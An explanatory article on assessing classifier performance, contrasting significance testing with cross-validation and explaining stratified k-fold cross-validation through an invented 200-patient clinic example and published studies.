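# Cross-validation and hypothesis testing as ways to judge how reliably a machine-learning classifier predicts

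## What does it mean to judge how well a classifier will predict?

A classifier is a rule that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, such as an email to junk or not junk. People use classifiers on cases whose class nobody knows yet, so they want to know how often the rule will be right on cases that weren't used to build it. Cross-validation estimates this by dividing the available data into parts, testing on each part a classifier built from the others, and averaging the results. Researchers use hypothesis testing to check whether an observed result, such as a difference in performance between two classifiers, is larger than chance would plausibly produce.

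The running example is an invented data set. A clinic has records on 200 patients, each with a few measurements and the result of a later, definitive examination for a certain disease. Twenty had the disease and 180 did not. The clinic wants to predict the disease from the measurements alone. Real medical data sets are often this small. Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, teach the subject using heart disease records from 270 patients, and Varoquaux and Colliot (2023), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models and Their Diagnostic Value*, note that medical studies often test their classifiers on about a hundred cases or fewer.

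### Learning algorithms and fitted classifiers

A learning algorithm turns a training set, a collection of cases with known classes, into a classifier. A fitted classifier is the rule the algorithm returns for one training set. If the clinic ran the same algorithm on 200 other patients, it would get a different fitted classifier with a different error rate. Authors use different terms for the two. Wright and colleagues use "model" only for the fitted rule and call the algorithm a "learner" or "inducer". Varoquaux and Colliot complain that the literature often conflates evaluating the rule with evaluating the algorithm.

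Which of them matters depends on the goal. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, gives two examples. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells fits one classifier and ships it in the machine, so it needs to know how accurate that classifier is. A company that sells a mail program with a trainable junk filter ships the learning algorithm, which builds a new classifier for each user from the messages that user has flagged, so it needs to know how well the algorithm does across many training sets. The clinic is like the instrument maker if it fits one classifier and keeps it for years, but closer to the mail company if it wants to publish a method for other hospitals to fit on their own patients.

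### Training error, generalisation error and the hold-out test

The easiest check is to count the mistakes a fitted classifier makes on the patients used to build it. This count, the training error, is usually too low to be a good guide to its errors on new patients. The problem is most obvious in decision trees. A decision tree sorts patients by a series of questions about their measurements, and an algorithm can keep adding questions until every patient is alone in a final group. Wright and colleagues point out that such a tree predicts its training data perfectly and may still fail on unseen data. If it made no errors on the 200 patients used to build it, the clinic would still know almost nothing about how well it would predict for the next patient. Less flexible algorithms have the same problem to a lesser degree, because any procedure that picks a rule for its fit to a sample also fits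 some of the chance patterns in that sample.

The quantity the clinic actually wants is the generalisation error, the expected error on new cases from the same population as the data. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, write it for a prediction rule f in essentially this form:

R(f) = E[ L(Y, f(X)) ]

X is the measurements of a new patient, Y is that patient's true class, and the loss L measures how bad the prediction f(X) is when the truth is Y. E is the average over the whole population. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, R(f) is the probability of misclassifying a new patient.

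That formula concerns one fitted classifier. For a learning algorithm A, which returns the classifier A(T) when it receives the training set T, there is a further average to take:

E(A) = average of R(A(T)) over all training sets T of a given size

In *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression*, Cao and Stringer (2026) distinguish R(A(T)), which depends on the particular training set, from E(A), which is a fixed number for the algorithm. They regard predicting R(A(T)) and estimating E(A) as substantively different tasks.

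Nobody observes the whole population, so both errors need estimating. The simplest method, a hold-out test, splits the data once and uses one part for training and the other for testing. Suppose the clinic puts 100 patients in each half, including ten of the ill. It fits a classifier on the training half and counts the errors on the test half. Cao and Stringer show that the expected share of errors among the test cases equals the generalisation error of the trained rule, so the estimate is unbiased, though only for that rule. If the clinic then refits on all 200 patients, it will be using an untested rule. Baygin and colleagues add that a half-and-half split can understate the final rule's performance, because the tested rule learned from only half the data.

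A classifier's measured performance also depends on which patients happen to be in the test set. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) warns against using the test error to define the gap between training performance and real performance, because the test error is only an estimate of the true error. This estimate can be very rough when there are few ill patients. Baygin and colleagues give the example of a data set of 120 cases, 20 of them positive. A 15% hold-out contains about three positives, so missing one more lowers the share of positives detected by roughly 33 percentage points.

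### The confusion matrix

A confusion matrix separately counts the ill patients a classifier misses and the healthy patients it wrongly flags as ill, whereas an error count adds them together. Suppose the clinic's hold-out test on 100 patients gave these results.

| | Classifier flags as ill | Classifier calls healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually ill | 7 true positives | 3 false negatives | 10 |
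| Actually healthy | 9 false positives | 81 true negatives | 90 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The true positive rate, also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of ill patients the classifier flags, here 7 of 10, or 70%. The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients it flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Medical authors usually report the complement, 90%, as specificity. Precision is the share of flagged patients who are ill, here 7 of 16, or 44%. Prevalence is the share of the whole group that is ill, 10%. Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, is 88%, so the error rate is 12%.

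Most classifiers first compute a score, then flag every patient whose score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more sick patients but also causes more false alarms. The right balance depends on what happens after a patient is flagged. In Varoquaux and Colliot's example, missing a brain tumour is the worse mistake if a human expert reviews every positive result, but a false alarm becomes the serious mistake if a positive result sends the patient straight to surgery.

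Precision differs from the two rates in that it depends on how common the disease is. Bayes' rule gives the relation, with TPR and FPR for the two rates:

precision = TPR × prevalence / [ TPR × prevalence + FPR × (1 − prevalence) ]

If the clinic used its classifier in a population where 1% of people are ill, and both rates stayed the same, precision would drop from 44% to about 7%. Varoquaux and Colliot give a more extreme example, in which a test has 99% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and one person in a thousand has the disease. Only about 1% of the people who test positive have it.

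### How a hypothesis test works

The clinic's seven hits could be luck. To test this, a researcher starts with a null hypothesis, the statement they try to reject. Here, the null hypothesis is that the flags have nothing to do with the disease, as if someone had handed out 16 flags at random among the 100 test patients. The researcher then chooses a test statistic, a number that measures how far the data depart from what we would expect if the null hypothesis were true. In this case, we can use the number of ill patients among those flagged. Random flagging would catch 1.6 ill patients on average, and the classifier caught seven.

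The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. For seven or more hits it is about 0.00007, so random flags would do this well roughly seven times in 100,000. Researchers usually fix a cut-off in advance, most often 0.05, and reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below it. Rejecting a null hypothesis that is true is a Type I error, and the cut-off limits how often that happens over many uses of the test.

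The opposite failure is to overlook a difference that exists. Power is the probability that a test detects such a difference, and small samples keep it low. With 16 flags and ten ill patients, four hits give a p-value of 0.051 and five give 0.009, so the clinic needs at least five for significance at the 0.05 level. A weaker classifier that catches 40% of ill patients in the long run and flags about as many people does carry real information about the disease, but it would reach five hits in only a little over a third of such test sets. Even well-powered studies often disagree. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) calculate in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that if a real effect exists and two studies each have 80% power, there is a 32% chance that one rejects the null hypothesis and the other does not.

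The p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so it is not the probability that the hypothesis is true, though it is easily misread that way. It also depends on the other assumptions behind the analysis. If the clinic had tried twenty classifiers and reported only the one with the smallest p-value, 0.00007 would overstate the evidence against the null hypothesis.

An estimate with a confidence interval shows the size of an effect and how precisely the data determine it, which a p-value alone does not. The clinic's estimate of the true positive rate is 70%, and a standard 95% confidence interval for 7 out of 10 runs from about 35% to 93%. For accuracy, the interval runs from about 80% to 94%. If the assumptions hold, 95% of intervals built this way over repeated samples contain the true value. A 95% interval contains roughly the values that a hypothesis test at the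 0.05 cut-off would not reject. The interval narrows slowly as data accumulate. According to Varoquaux and Colliot, a classifier with a true accuracy of 90% will score within about 6 points of that on 100 test cases, 2 points on 1,000 and 0.6 on 10,000.

The format in which results are reported affects what readers conclude. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how researchers, students and professionals interpret such results. In the research it covers on Australian students, 39% took a non-significant test result to mean "no effect", compared with 13% of students who saw confidence intervals. Misreadings of intervals were also common, so using them helps only in part.

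### Three questions that need different methods

People who ask whether a classifier is "good" may want to know how well it will predict, whether it beats chance, or whether it beats another classifier. The first question calls for an estimate of predictive performance, preferably with an uncertainty interval. The second calls for a test of the null hypothesis that the predictions are unrelated to the true labels. The third calls for comparing both classifiers on the same task and accounting for uncertainty in the difference in their performance.

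The answers can differ widely, as they do for the clinic. Its classifier does much better than random flagging, but it is less accurate than a rule that ignores the measurements and calls every patient healthy. That rule would be right for 90 of the 100 patients, two more than the classifier, though few clinics would prefer it because it finds none of the ill. A small gap between two serious candidates is harder to interpret. Varoquaux and Colliot imagine one algorithm with an accuracy of 75% and another with 72% on 100 test cases. The lead is only three cases, which an unrepresentative sample could easily explain.

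Dietterich's finer taxonomy of these questions first separates work on a single domain (one application, such as the clinic's disease) from work across many. It then divides single-domain questions by whether they concern classifiers or learning algorithms, whether the aim is to estimate accuracy or to choose between candidates, and whether the sample is large or small. These three distinctions give eight questions, which have different methods, though some have none.

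| Aim, within one domain | Large sample | Small sample |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one fitted classifier | Separate test set, with a binomial confidence interval | No direct method; the accuracy of the algorithm on training sets of similar size stands in |
| Choice between two fitted classifiers | Both on one test set, compared by McNemar's test | No direct method; take the classifier whose algorithm usually does better |
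| Accuracy of a learning algorithm | Several separate training sets and one test set, results averaged | Resampling, for example stratified cross-validation |
| Choice between two learning algorithms | Several separate training sets and one test set, with an analysis of variance | Tests based on hold-out or resampling |

McNemar's test uses only the cases that one classifier gets wrong and the other gets right. An analysis of variance divides the differences in results among their causes, such as the algorithm and the training set. The ninth question is which of two algorithms will do better on new domains, given data from several domains. Dietterich calls it perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in machine learning. His scheme has no separate branch for whether a classifier beats chance, but one can treat that as a choice between the classifier and a rule that ignores the measurements.

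The clinic has a small sample, and the methods for that case use resampling, which trains the algorithm on somewhat fewer cases than the full data set contains. The results therefore apply to a classifier trained on the full data set only if performance changes smoothly with the size of the training set. Dietterich reports that this usually holds in practice, but research on learning curves has found exceptions.

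He also lists four sources of random variation that can mislead anyone comparing two learning algorithms:

- **Test data.** One classifier may do better on a particular test set although the two would do equally well on the whole population. Small test sets make this worse.
- **Training data.** One algorithm may do better on a particular training set although the two are equally accurate on average. Decision trees are especially prone to this, since adding or deleting a few cases can change the tree a great deal.
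- **Internal randomness.** Many neural networks start training from random weights, so the same algorithm can return a different classifier from the same data.
- **Label noise.** If a fixed fraction of the test cases carry randomly wrong labels, no algorithm can achieve an error rate below that fraction.

A researcher can use the size of the test set to account for label noise and for variation from the choice of test cases. Measuring variation from the training data and from the algorithm's internal randomness requires running the algorithm several times and comparing the resulting classifiers. The clinic split its data only once, so its interval of 80% to 94% describes one rule from one training half. To learn how the algorithm would perform on other training sets, the clinic must either divide its 200 patients into much smaller separate groups or train repeatedly on sets that share patients,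 and results from overlapping sets are not independent of one another.

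## Why is cross-validation often preferred to significance testing when the aim is prediction?

The clinic could skip the repeated training and instead run a significance test on each measurement, as researchers in many fields do. These researchers compare each measurement's average in ill and healthy patients, or they fit a regression model, which predicts the outcome from a weighted sum of the measurements, and test whether each weight (a coefficient) differs from zero. They then report the measurements with small p-values as "predictors" of the disease.

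A small p-value in such a test is evidence that two group means differ, or that a coefficient is not zero. The clinic wants to know the generalisation error, which the p-value does not measure. Group means can differ even when the error rate is close to that of guessing, and a variable that would predict well can have a large p-value if the sample is small. Cross-validation estimates the generalisation error directly by counting mistakes on patients left out of training.

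Li and Tong (2020), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing Versus Machine-Learning Binary Classification*, point out that researchers know the true classes of their test cases, so they can see which predictions were right. They cannot check whether a null hypothesis is true, so they cannot observe a significance test's power in their data. Significance tests also require assumptions about how results would vary under the null hypothesis. Kang, Rancati and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Learning and Radiogenomics*, say such assumptions are hard to justify for problems as complex as speech or image recognition, and give this as one reason why formal tests are rare in machine learning.

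### Significant but nearly useless, and the reverse

Suppose researchers measure a substance in the blood of 5,000 ill and 5,000 healthy people. The values in each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and the mean is 0.1 standard deviations higher among the ill. The usual test statistic, z, is the observed difference divided by its standard error, the typical size of its chance variation. With n people in each group and a true difference of d standard deviations, z is on average

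z = d × √(n/2) = 0.1 × √2500 = 5

A z of 5 has a p-value of about 0.0000006, less than one in a million. Yet the two distributions overlap almost completely. The AUC, the chance that a random ill person has a higher value than a random healthy one, is

AUC = Φ(d/√2) = Φ(0.071) ≈ 0.53

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Guessing gives 0.5. If half of all new cases are ill, the most accurate rule puts its threshold midway between the two means and is right Φ(d/2) of the time, or about 52%. If only one person in ten is ill, as at the clinic, the most accurate rule flags a person only when the value is some 22 standard deviations above the healthy mean. In practice it flags nobody.

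The sample size n appears in the formula for z but not in the formulas for AUC and accuracy, so more data lower the p-value of a weak predictor without making it predict any better.

| Gap between group means | People per group | Chance that p is below 0.05 | AUC | Best accuracy, equal classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 standard deviations | 10 | about 6% | 0.53 | 52% |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 5,000 | 99.9% | 0.53 | 52% |
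| 1 standard deviation | 10 | 56% | 0.76 | 69% |
| 1 standard deviation | 5,000 | almost 100% | 0.76 | 69% |

Small samples cause the opposite mistake. A variable whose mean differs by one standard deviation between two groups is well worth using for prediction, but with ten people in each group, a researcher who kept only significant variables would discard it 44% of the time. Cross-validation would also give a very rough estimate with twenty people, but it would at least be an estimate of predictive accuracy.

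The review *Variable selection for causal inference, prediction, and descriptive research* (2025) warns that selecting variables by p-value keeps those with tiny effects when data are plentiful and drops useful ones when data are scarce. It adds that the coefficients of the selected variables tend to be too large, because a variable is more likely to pass the test in a sample that happens to exaggerate its effect.

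A variable can also miss significance because it overlaps with another. If two measurements carry nearly the same information, their separate effects are hard to estimate, so both coefficients have large standard errors. A weighted sum of the two measurements may still predict well. *Resolving Interpretation Challenges in Machine Learning Feature Selection With an Iterative Approach* (2026), a study of biomedical pain data, found regression models that predicted moderately well even though their coefficients were often non-significant. It lists such overlap, small samples and noise as common causes of high p-values.

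A variable can be significantly associated with an outcome and still add almost nothing to its prediction. Okuma, Ishige and Kikuchi (2026), in *Evaluating a candidate predictor beyond statistical significance*, examined whether air pressure predicts daily attendance at a Japanese psychiatric day-care unit. Attendance is a count, not a class, but the same reasoning applies to classifiers. Pressure was significantly associated with attendance in each of four years, with p-values between 0.039 and less than 0.001. They then trained models on earlier days and tested them on later ones, measuring performance by R², the share of variation in attendance that the predictions explain. A model using only the weekday and attendance two weeks earlier reached an R² of 0.55 to 0.69. Adding pressure changed this by +0.003, +0.003, −0.018 and +0.030 in the four years.

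The result depends heavily on what the unit already knew. Patients attended on assigned weekdays, so little variation remained for the weather to explain. Pressure might add more in a unit with a looser timetable, which is a reason to measure predictive gain against a realistic baseline. Although the p-values came from models that included the same weekday and attendance variables, they did not show how small the gain would be.

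Simulations are useful because researchers know the true effects. *An Entropy-based Coefficient of Determination with Adjustment of Optimization Bias* (2026) describes simulations in which conventional tests detected a group of weak variables in 87% to 98% of runs. A rule that required the variables to raise a measure of predictive R² by at least 0.05 selected them in only 32.7% of runs, and raising the threshold to 0.1 cut this to 6%. The selection rate depends on the threshold, which researchers set by judging how much improvement is worth having.

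### Would reporting effect sizes be enough?

A defender of conventional statistics could fairly reply that the blood example is only an argument against reading p-values alone. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 0.06 to 0.14 standard deviations. That converts to an AUC between 0.52 and 0.54, which shows without cross-validation that the substance is useless for diagnosis.

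This works for a single variable whose distribution is known, but not for a classifier that combines many measurements, because the algorithm fitted the weights to the same data that the researcher would use to judge them. Yarkoni and Westfall (2017), in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology*, show how large the resulting error can be. With 50 people and 20 weak predictors, a regression model has an average R² of 0.45 on the data used to fit it, but only 0.02 on new people from the same population. A standard correction for the number of predictors lowers the first figure to about 0.07, which is still more than three times the R² on new people. With 200 people and five stronger predictors, the two averages are nearly equal, at 0.32 and 0.30.

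The case for cross-validation is strongest when the model is flexible and the sample is small. There is least reason to use it for a single variable in a large sample, where a confidence interval for the effect would be enough.

### How the argument developed

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, credits Stone (1974) and Geisser (1975) with developing cross-validation. Stone used it both to choose a prediction rule and to assess the predictions. Geisser also argued on philosophical grounds that predicting observable quantities matters much more than estimating parameters, which he thought were often artificial constructs. On this view, a coefficient is only a means of making predictions, so testing whether it is zero is of little interest in itself.

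Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided statisticians into two cultures. Those in the first assume that a particular random process generated the data, then estimate and test its parameters. Those in the second treat the process as unknown and choose an algorithm by its predictive accuracy. He estimated that only 2% of statisticians belonged to the second. He argued that his profession's commitment to the first approach had produced irrelevant theory and questionable scientific conclusions, and had kept statisticians away from better tools and interesting problems. Breiman had left academic probability theory to work as a consultant, and Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, recalls that an early project was to forecast the next day's ozone levels from hundreds of variables. Nobody could be confident of assuming the right process for a problem like that, and a conclusion about a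 coefficient is only as reliable as the assumed process. Breiman wanted statisticians to use a wider set of tools, which could still include data models.

Shmueli gave the distinction a more even-handed treatment. She defines explanatory modelling as the use of statistical models to test causal theories, and predictive modelling as their use to predict new observations. Her main mathematical argument starts from a standard formula for the expected squared error of a prediction:

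expected squared error = Var(Y) + bias² + variance of the fitted prediction

Var(Y) is the variation that would remain even with a perfect model. Bias is the error from using the wrong form of model, and the last term, estimation variance, is the error from estimating the model from a limited sample. Researchers testing a theory want little bias, because a biased model misrepresents the theory. When the aim is prediction, they want the smallest total error and may accept more bias to reduce estimation variance.

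A variable can improve a model's predictions without reaching statistical significance. Suppose a regression model could include one more variable, unrelated to the others, with a true coefficient β. Leaving it out adds an error proportional to β², while including it adds an error proportional to the square of the standard error, because β must be estimated. The correct model, which includes the variable, therefore predicts worse than the incorrect one whenever β is smaller than its standard error. A significance test requires an estimate of at least about two standard errors. A variable whose true coefficient is 1.5 standard errors would improve predictions on average but reach significance in only about a third of samples.

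Shmueli concludes that significance plays "a minor or no role" in assessing predictive performance. One of her examples is the contest in which Netflix offered a million dollars for better predictions of its customers' film ratings. A leading team added details such as each film's actors and director to its well-tuned models. The team was sure that these details carried a real signal about viewers' tastes, but they did not improve the models' accuracy. Shmueli also cites her survey with Koppius of 1,072 articles in two leading information systems journals. Fifty-two made predictive claims from data, and only seven modelled or tested prediction properly.

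Geneticists had found many gene variants with highly significant links to common diseases, but the variants did little to predict who would fall ill. Lo and colleagues (2015), in *Why significant variables aren't automatically good predictors*, argue that significance and predictive strength depend on different properties of the underlying distributions, so choosing variables with the smallest p-values can miss the best predictors. For example, suppose half of all people carry variant A, half independently carry variant B, and a disease strikes exactly those who carry only one of the two. The disease rate is then the same with or without A, and the same with or without B. Testing each variant separately would miss their link to the disease, although together they predict it perfectly.

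On a much-studied breast cancer data set, the selection method that Lo and colleagues favour cut the classification error from 30% to 8%. This result comes from one data set and compares whole procedures, so it does not show how much of the earlier error was due to selection by significance. Cross-validation alone would not have solved the problem of the paired variants either, because it only scores the candidates it is given, and some algorithm must first include the two variants together in a candidate.

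Yarkoni and Westfall brought the argument to psychology, where many published findings had failed to replicate. They treat p-hacking, or trying several analyses and keeping the one with the best p-value, as a form of overfitting by the researcher. A researcher who is free to choose, for instance, which cases to exclude or which outcome to report can pick up chance patterns, just as a flexible model can. They recommend using large samples and judging models on data not used to fit them. They think this would also produce better explanations in the long run.

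Yarkoni and Westfall also acknowledge that even careful studies can have modest predictive accuracy. One study used brain scans, genes and behaviour at age 14 to predict which of 692 adolescents would be binge drinkers at 16. Its best accuracy was 70%, compared with 55% by chance. Yarkoni and Westfall estimate that a clinician could have done almost as well by asking the teenagers whether they smoked.

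### When a question calls for a test

According to Li and Tong, hypothesis testing suits questions about a population, such as whether a gene's activity differs between people with and without a disease. Classification suits questions about an individual case, such as whether a particular patient has the disease. To choose between them, Li and Tong suggest checking whether the data already contain known answers to the question, as a training set does, and how many cases each decision will use. A test combines many cases to reach one decision, while a classifier makes a separate decision for each case.

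They illustrate the difference by imagining that researchers have measured everyone in the world. If the gene's activity differs between the two groups, the researchers are certain to see it, so the test has a power of 1. A classifier trained on everyone except one person could still be wrong about that person, because two people can have identical measurements even if only one of them is ill.

Li and Tong then apply their checklist to TUSON, a program that identifies genes whose mutations drive cancer. It tests how far each gene differs from genes known to be harmless and combines the p-values. Li and Tong object that each test uses only a single gene, that the program makes little use of the known cancer genes, and that it combines correlated p-values with a method that assumes they are independent. They recommend training a classifier on the known cancer genes and the known harmless ones,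 and choosing the algorithm by cross-validation. They report that this gave more accurate results.

Under their scheme, however, significance testing is still relevant to classifiers. How well a classifier performs is a fact about the population, so whether it beats chance or a rival is the kind of question they assign to testing.

A good cross-validation score is also not enough to answer questions about cause and mechanism. In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, Judea Pearl (2020) recalls being unhappy with Breiman's emphasis on prediction, having read the 2001 paper as an attempt to separate models that describe data from models of the process that generates them. A classifier that uses blood pressure successfully does not show the clinic whether lowering a patient's blood pressure would prevent the disease, because the blood pressure may be a consequence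 of the disease. A significant coefficient would not establish a cause either, without a suitable experiment or defensible assumptions about what else affects the outcome. Significance testing is appropriate when one of these is available, for instance in a randomised trial of a treatment.

Del Giudice (2024), in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, warns against treating models built to predict as explanations. Many such models shrink their coefficients towards zero to reduce variance. One popular method, the LASSO, sets many of them to exactly zero, so it tends to produce a model with few variables even when many matter. A variable may also get a large weight only because researchers measured it more precisely than the others. Models that predict equally well can suggest conflicting explanations. Kang and colleagues cite a comparison of five breast cancer models based on gene activity,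 in which four gave patients largely the same prognoses despite using very different genes.

Cross-validation also does not control the rate of false findings. *Sequential Selection Procedures and False Discovery Rate Control* (G'Sell et al., 2013) notes that choosing the model with the lowest estimated prediction error generally gives no guarantee about the significance of its variables. Irrelevant variables get into the model because each one increases the variance of the predictions only slightly, and the noise in the cross-validation estimate can easily hide that increase.

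Stone proved in 1977 that, in large samples, leave-one-out cross-validation chooses the same model as the Akaike information criterion, a score that penalises each extra coefficient. When two regression models differ only by one irrelevant variable, the criterion picks the larger model about 16% of the time, whereas a test at the 0.05 level would do so 5% of the time. In this setting, choosing by cross-validation amounts to testing with a looser cut-off. That suits prediction, where omitting a useful variable often harms predictions more than including a useless one, but it would be a poor way to decide which genes deserve years of laboratory work.

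A researcher can also test predictive performance directly. *AICO* (2026) proposes such a test for single variables. The researcher trains a model on one part of the data, then replaces the variable's values in the other part with a fixed typical value, such as its average in the training data. If the errors on those test cases grow systematically, the variable contributes to the model's predictions, and the p-value measures the evidence for that contribution. In a large sample, even a negligible gain in prediction can be significant. A researcher can also test a whole classifier by comparing its cross-validated score with the scores it gets after the class labels are shuffled.

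Some studies use both methods, each for the question it suits. In *Combining magnetoencephalography with magnetic resonance imaging enhances learning of surrogate-biomarkers*, Engemann, Kozynets and colleagues (2020) predicted people's ages from brain scans in a data set of 674 people. In cross-validation, the average error was about 6 years with anatomical scans alone and 4.7 years when two measures of brain activity were added, compared with 15.5 years for guessing the average age. The team then used conventional significance tests to check whether people whose brains appeared older than their years differed on 38 psychological and health scores, because it expected small effects in healthy volunteers. With its best models, the team found links with seven to nine of the scores at the 0.05 level, before correction for the number of tests, where chance alone would produce about two. The team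 reported a range of differences across the test folds for the improvement from 6 to 4.7 years but gave no p-value, explaining that dependable p-values are hard to obtain when both models are cross-validated on the same data.

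## How does stratified k-fold cross-validation work, and how should the folds be chosen?

The clinic's hold-out test used half of the patients for training and the other half, which included only ten ill people, for testing. K-fold cross-validation divides the same 200 records into k parts, called folds, and uses each fold in turn to test a classifier trained on the other folds, so every patient is a test case exactly once. In the stratified version, each fold has class proportions as close as possible to those of the whole data set.

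### The procedure

For a learning algorithm A, n cases and k folds:

1. Separate the cases by class and shuffle each class.
2. Deal the cases of each class out to the k folds in turn, like cards, so that the folds' counts of any class differ by at most one.
3. Set fold 1 aside and run A on the other k − 1 folds. This includes every step that learns from the data, such as rescaling the measurements or selecting variables.
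4. Use the resulting classifier to predict the cases in fold 1, and record the loss for each.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each of the other folds, training from scratch each time.
6. Average the n recorded losses.

In symbols, with f_j for the classifier trained without fold j, the score is

CV = (1/n) × Σ_j Σ_(i in fold j) L(y_i, f_j(x_i))

With a loss of 1 for each mistake, CV is the share of all n cases that the classifiers got wrong. When the folds are equal in size, it is also the average of the error rates on the k folds.

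With k = 10, each fold of the clinic's data has 2 ill and 18 healthy patients, and each training set has 18 ill and 162 healthy patients. Suppose the results were as follows.

| Fold | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found (of 2) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 14 of 20 |
| Healthy patients flagged (of 18) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 18 of 180 |
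| Errors (of 20) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 24 of 200 |

The cross-validated error is 24/200, or 12%, with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 10%. These rates match those from the hold-out test but come from twice as many test patients. A single fold's result means little by itself, because the error ranges from 5% to 20% across folds and the true positive rate in each fold can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The spread between folds does not directly give a confidence interval, because the training sets overlap.

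The clinic would normally discard the ten classifiers and run the algorithm once more on all 200 patients to get the classifier it will use. If some patients contributed several records, all of a patient's records belong in the same fold. If the clinic also uses cross-validation to choose the algorithm's settings, it needs a second cross-validation loop inside each training set.

### What stratification prevents

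Suppose a data set has 100 cases, 10 of them positive, and a researcher divides it into ten folds of ten at random. The probability that a given fold contains no positive case is

(90/100) × (89/99) × … × (81/91) ≈ 0.33

so on average about three of the ten folds have none. Recall in such a fold is zero divided by zero. The AUC is undefined too, because there is no positive case to compare with the negative ones. Some programs record a recall of zero for the fold, which lowers the average for no good reason, and others leave the fold out. Only about one random division in 1,700 gives every fold exactly one positive case, whereas stratification always does. The clinic has twice as many cases, but a random fold of 20 patients would still contain no ill ones about 11% of the time.

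Random division also means that any class over-represented in the training set is under-represented in the test set, and vice versa. Kohavi (1995), in *A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection*, demonstrates this with Fisher's iris data, which describe 50 flowers from each of three species. His learning algorithm ignores the measurements and always predicts the most common species in the training set, so its accuracy should be 33.3%. Over 500 random hold-out tests, with a third of the flowers in each test set, the average was only 21.68%, because the most common species in the training set was always under-represented in the test set. In leave-one-out cross-validation, each fold is a single flower. Removing that flower makes its species the least common in the training set, so the algorithm always predicts another species. The estimated accuracy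 is 0% in every fold, so a researcher would see no variation between folds that might reveal the problem. With ten stratified folds, each training set has 45 flowers of each species, and the estimate is the correct 33.3%.

Stratification makes less difference when the classes are equally common and the classifier has learned to distinguish them. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) compared random with stratified splits on PatchCamelyon, a large collection of small images from lymph node scans. About half the images show cancer. They trained four neural networks on 400 images at a time, over 100 repetitions. For three of the networks, which reached accuracies of 78% to 82%, stratification had no detectable effect on the variance of the score.

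The fourth network, ViT-B/16, learned little under the same training settings. Its average accuracy was 58%, and it often gave nearly the same prediction for every image. The accuracy of a constant prediction is the share of the test set that belongs to the predicted class, and in a random test set of 100 images this share has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Stratifying a single split halved the variance of this network's accuracy and reduced the variance of its Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome) by a factor of 35. Part of this benefit probably arises because random splits do not test every image equally often. Over a complete k-fold pass, the test cases have the same class proportions as the data set whether or not the folds are stratified.

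Because the classes were balanced, we cannot conclude from this experiment that stratification is unnecessary when one patient in ten is ill. Stratification takes almost no extra effort, and Eve and colleagues found no case in which it detectably raised the variance. They recommend it for every classification task. However, if every fold is to contain a case from the rarest class, k cannot exceed the number of cases in that class, so the clinic could use at most 20 folds.

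### How the number of folds affects bias and cost

With k folds, each training set contains only (k − 1)/k of the data, so cross-validation tends to overestimate the error of a classifier trained on all the data, as the half-and-half hold-out test does. The table illustrates this for the clinic, supposing that the algorithm's true error with m training patients were 0.10 + 4/m, which is 12% for all 200 patients.

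| Folds | Test patients per fold | Ill patients per fold | Training patients | Classifiers to fit | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 2 | 14.0% |
| 5 | 40 | 4 | 160 | 5 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 20 | 2 | 180 | 10 | 12.2% |
| 20 | 10 | 1 | 190 | 20 | 12.1% |
| 200 (leave-one-out) | 1 | 0 or 1 | 199 | 200 | 12.0% |

Going from two folds to ten removes most of the bias and requires eight more fits. Going from ten to 200 removes another fifth of a percentage point and requires 190 more. Those extra fits take seconds for a small regression model but may be infeasible for a large neural network. The bias also depends on how steep the learning curve is at the training-set size used. If performance had already levelled off at 100 patients, even two folds would give almost no bias.

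Kohavi's experiment established ten stratified folds as the usual choice. He made more than half a million runs of two algorithms: C4.5, which builds decision trees, and naive Bayes, which combines the measurements as if they were independent within each class. He used six real data sets (on breast cancer, chess, thyroid disease, mushrooms, soybeans and vehicles) and a seventh with random labels. Each real set had more than 500 cases, so he could draw a small sample for cross-validation and use the remaining cases to measure the resulting classifier's true accuracy. He repeated the cross-validation on 50 samples from each data set.

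Kohavi found that two and five folds clearly underestimated accuracy where the learning curve was steep. Ten folds gave reasonably good estimates, and 20 were almost unbiased. Stratification reduced the underestimate. On the vehicle data, it raised C4.5's estimated accuracy by 2.8% with two folds and 1.9% with five. It also lowered the variance slightly. The scores varied a lot with two folds for both algorithms, and with leave-one-out for C4.5 on three of the seven data sets. Kohavi recommended stratified ten-fold cross-validation for choosing between classifiers, even when there is enough computing power for more folds. He accepted some bias in return for lower variance, assuming that the bias affects all the candidates about equally.

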